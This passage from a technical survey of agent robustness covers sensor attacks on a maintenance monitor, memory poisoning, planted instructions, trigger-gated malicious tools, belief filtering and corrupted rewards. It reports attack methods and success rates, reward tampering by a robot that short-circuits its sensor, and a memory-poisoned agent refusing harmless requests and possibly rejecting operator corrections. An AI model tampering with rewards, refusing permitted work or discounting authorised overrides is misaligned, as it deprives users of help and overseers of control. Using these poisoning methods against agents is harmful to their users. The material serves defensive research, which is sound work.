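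When the decision check ran alone, it made the sensor attack more successful. Under attack, the rule called for immediate maintenance on healthy engines. The language model often chose a harmless inspection instead, but the check overruled it. The decision check relies on the interval being sound, and only the anchor check safeguards that.

ConfGuard misses planted text that leaves the urgency correct but changes the part number, the technician's qualification or the service date. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that such errors cost far less than an engine failure, and they recommend adding origin tracking to catch them.

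### Anchors that go stale

In the example with the anchor at 75, suppose the estimate drops to 50 because the latest sensor data show damage that earlier data did not. The monitor rejects the estimate and keeps the old history. One cycle later the anchor is 74 and the estimate is 49, so the gap is still 25 and the monitor rejects the estimate again. The Kalman filter can lock out in the same way, but its gate widens slowly after a rejection. Here the lock-out is worse because the anchor and the correct estimate fall at the same rate, so the gap never closes unless the estimate changes for another reason. An overhaul would cause the same problem because it increases the actual remaining life, and the operator would have to clear the history after each one.

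Lock-out does less harm when every rejection goes to a person, but an attacker can then try to cause rejections. One attack designed to trip the monitor sent 96.1% of decisions to human planners, who would have had to do the agent's work.

An attacker can also move the anchor by stealthy drift, because every admitted estimate enters the history. An attacker who did this at every window could eventually trigger needless maintenance in 63.8% of healthy windows with k = 30, and in 86.8% with k = 5. The physical law limits only the speed of this drift, so an estimate at the cap needs at least four windows to reach a false alarm.

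Arunkumar and colleagues tried updating the anchor only when somebody inspects the machine. Inspections every 25 cycles reduced the attacker's reach from 63.8% to 48.0%, but inspections every 50 cycles increased it to 65.5% because the old anchor no longer followed the machine closely.

Chang (2026), in *TRW*, proposes using the pending decision to determine when to take a new observation. In a simulated flood rescue, a planner holds beliefs, such as that a boat can pass through a channel, and each belief has an expiry time. The planner requests a new observation, such as a drone flight, if the result could change its choice of route or if a reading differs from the prediction by more than a declared tolerance. If the longer route is best at any plausible water level, checking the channel would not change the choice. The planner took fewer actions based on outdated beliefs than one using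 the best fixed schedule, but it also completed fewer rescue opportunities.

### Memory as the reference

A web page can corrupt an agent's long-term memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes how the page becomes part of the session's record, the memory system may save it, and later sessions then begin from the altered state. ConfGuard's history can also be corrupted, but its tolerance limits how much it can change at each step. Without such a limit, a saved sentence can change an agent's beliefs by any amount at once.

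Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted false facts about the user in documents and web pages that an assistant would read. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of them and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. When a later conversation retrieved a false memory, the assistant took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these success rates are for separate stages, not a whole attack. If an agent saves 95% of false memories, retrieves a given one in a tenth of conversations and acts on it 75% of the time, the attack succeeds in about 7% of conversations. But the false memory stays stored, so the attacker gets another chance in every later conversation.

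*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that six classes of memory attack on two agents succeeded about 50% of the time on average. The attacks succeeded more often against agents that read and wrote memory more freely. Memory systems commonly return entries without checking where they came from. Defences against malicious text in the prompt gave only partial protection.

Poisoning can also be gradual. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes an attack called MemCollusion, which plants fragments that are harmful only in combination. A filter that checks each fragment on arrival will accept all of them, just as a gate accepts each step of a stealthy drift. *DriftGuard* instead checks memories when the agent uses them, and estimates how much each one contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour.

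### False readings and injected instructions

A thermometer can only give a wrong temperature, but text can also contain instructions meant to change what an agent does. If a manual gives the maximum temperature of a bearing as 90 °C when it is really 70 °C, that is a false reading, and a better source can correct it. If the manual instead contains the planted line "replace this unit today and skip the inspection", the error bound no longer applies, because an instruction has no true value to be near. The agent has to decide whether this source may give it orders. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction for robots, classifying planted words in a scene as an attack through the environment and altered light or pixels as an attack on the sensor.

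Systems that track the origin of data address the second problem. Arunkumar and colleagues describe one such system, CaMeL (2025), which takes the plan from the user's request alone, runs it in a restricted interpreter, and records where each value came from. Text from a manual can supply a value to the plan, but it cannot add a step. CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a common test of agents that face planted instructions.

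Origin tracking cannot detect a false value from a permitted source. If altered sensor data make a healthy engine appear to have three cycles left, the estimate still comes from the right network through the right channel. In the table, origin tracking alone left the sensor attack at 54%, the same as no monitor. A physical check detects many such errors, but it cannot verify the part number in a work order, because no law of wear determines that number.

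Origin tracking also left the attack on urgency at 29%. The monitor in that test, which follows a system called Progent rather than CaMeL, looks for arguments that derive from retrieved text, but the language model chose the urgency itself after reading the text. A system that fixed the plan before the model read any manual might block this attack, but Arunkumar and colleagues did not test one. Such a system would also have to allow for the instructions that maintenance manuals legitimately contain.

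### Tools that pass every trial

An agent may try a new tool a few times and trust it if the results look right. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that exploit this. These tools give plausible results during the trials and do harm only when the agent's final call contains a certain combination of settings. In one example, a search tool becomes harmful when the agent exports results with cross-checking turned off and certain other settings in place.

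Their benchmark has 1,970 episodes and pairs harmful calls with similar safe ones. In each episode, the agent tries the tool three times, first to collect a normal response, then to check that identifiers and checksums agree, and finally to run a test in a sandbox. A defence then decides whether to allow the final call. Their own defence, VISTA-Guard, counts the warnings and mismatches in the trials and gives these counts, along with the settings of the final call, to a fine-tuned language model that estimates the risk.

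| Defence | Harmful calls allowed | Safe calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| VISTA-Guard with Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 18.8% |
| The same Llama model, final call only | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| The same Llama model, trials only | 12.8% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, without fine-tuning | 22.2% | 80.4% |

Neither the trials nor the final call was enough by itself. In a separate test on unfamiliar tools, VISTA-Guard allowed 2.4% of harmful calls but rejected 25.5% of safe ones.

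The results depend on the harmful tools leaving some trace in the trials. In Yan and colleagues' worked example, two of the three trials reported a changed checksum. If a tool behaved perfectly until its trigger, the defence could evaluate only the final call, and the Llama model rejected 89% of safe calls in that situation. Yan and colleagues list attackers who adapt to the defence as an open problem.

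### Probabilities outside the language model

An agent can keep a probability for each possible state of the world and adjust these probabilities with each report, rather than accepting or rejecting the report outright. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) does this in a program outside the language model. At each step, the program first updates the probabilities with a model of how the world changes. It then multiplies each one by the chance of getting the latest report in that state, and rescales them to add up to one. The language model chooses an action from these probabilities alone. It isn't given the raw log, because the wording or order of the reports could then affect its choice.

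Suppose a server has a 10% chance of being compromised, and a scanner raises an alarm on 80% of compromised servers and 10% of clean ones. One alarm raises the probability of compromise to 47%, and a second independent alarm raises it to 88%. If the second alarm is only a copy of the first, the correct figure is still 47%. An agent will get this right only if its model includes the possibility of copied alarms.

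On a standard decision puzzle and a simulated network attack, the combined system earned higher returns and had better-calibrated beliefs than language models that worked from the log. The proof that it can act optimally requires correct probabilities for how the world changes and for what the agent would observe in each state, but nobody knows these probabilities for an arbitrary web page.

Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, uses a language model to fill this gap. In his example from finance, the model reads market data and returns a probability for each of four market conditions, from calm to crisis. He calls it a "probabilistic semantic sensor". A separate filter combines its answer q with the earlier belief b̃, carried forward by a model of how markets change:

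new probability of state s ∝ q(s)^η · b̃(s)

The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the filter gives the language model's report. In a simplified example with two states, the earlier belief puts the chance of a crisis at 10% and the language model reports 95%. The updated chance is 68% with η = 1, 33% with η = 0.5, and 10% with η = 0.

Lowering η reduces the influence of a report but doesn't cap it. If the language model outputs 99.9%, the result with η = 0.5 is still 78%. Repeated false reports also add up, as in stealthy drift. Capping a report's influence would require limiting how close the language model's answer can get to 0 or 1.

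This arrangement limits what planted instructions can do, because the language model can return only probabilities and a separate rule chooses the trades. A hidden command to sell everything cannot trigger a sale by itself. At worst it distorts the probabilities, and the filter can weigh that false reading against earlier evidence.

The designer also has to choose the right list of possible states. Dixon's *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a case in which the probability of a crisis stayed high although the market did well. He suggests that the "crisis" state had absorbed several kinds of uncertainty. Careful updating cannot fix a poorly chosen list. If the list has no state for a corrupted source, the filter must treat every false report as evidence about the world.

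### Corrupted rewards

An agent trained by reinforcement learning receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The reward is also an observation, so it can be corrupted. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. They ask when an agent could still learn the true rewards.

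Without further assumptions, an agent cannot work out the true rewards from the ones it observes. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any world then has a counterpart in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent receives the same observations in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's loss by how much less true reward it gets than the best possible agent, and prove that any agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst agent. The earlier tie between two pairs of thermometers presents the same difficulty.

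Limiting the number of corrupted states does not guarantee that an agent will find high true reward. Everitt and colleagues consider worlds with at most q corrupted states, in which the agent can move anywhere and most states have fairly good rewards. They construct cases where an agent that seeks the highest observed reward settles in a state with the lowest true reward. An agent that reasons about which rewards are probably corrupted can do just as badly. Either agent can read a state's reward only while in that state, so no observation from another state contradicts the false value.

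The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state from other states. For example, a person might tell the robot while it is in the kitchen that standing in the shower is useless. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case the agent takes a majority vote.

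More than 2q means at least 2q + 1, which is the threshold for one trusted combiner with f, the number of faulty sensors, replaced by q, the number of places where the agent's observations go wrong. A state known to be safe is like an authenticated reading, so one is enough. As with sensors, the reports must fail separately. If the person in the kitchen is mistaken about showers, the robot will hear the same mistake in every room. Everitt and colleagues say this assumption suits sensor faults better than human errors of judgement.

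### Rejecting an honest correction

The agent that reasons about corrupted rewards can fail by discounting a signal that was correct. An agent can also wrongly discount a person's correction because it contradicts what the agent already believes. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) demonstrates an extreme case on OpenClaw, an autonomous agent. An attacker planted a false policy rule in its memory, and it then refused harmless requests in later sessions. Repeating a request does not help, because the agent judges it against the false rule.

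Agents can also accept corrections too easily. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. Its benchmark has 365 tasks and covers 14 models. In some tasks, the agent cannot check the accusation by inspecting the files it has. On these, an agent would damage correct work if it always trusted the user and leave real mistakes in place if it always trusted its own work.

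The distinction between readings and instructions helps with part of this problem. If a user says that a machine was overhauled last week, the agent can treat this as a reading and check it against the maintenance record. If an authorised operator orders the agent to stop, the agent needs to check who sent the order, but not whether the order fits its beliefs. Otherwise, an agent with a poisoned memory might reject the command that would let somebody repair it. The NASA handbook's override command for navigation filters follows the same reasoning.
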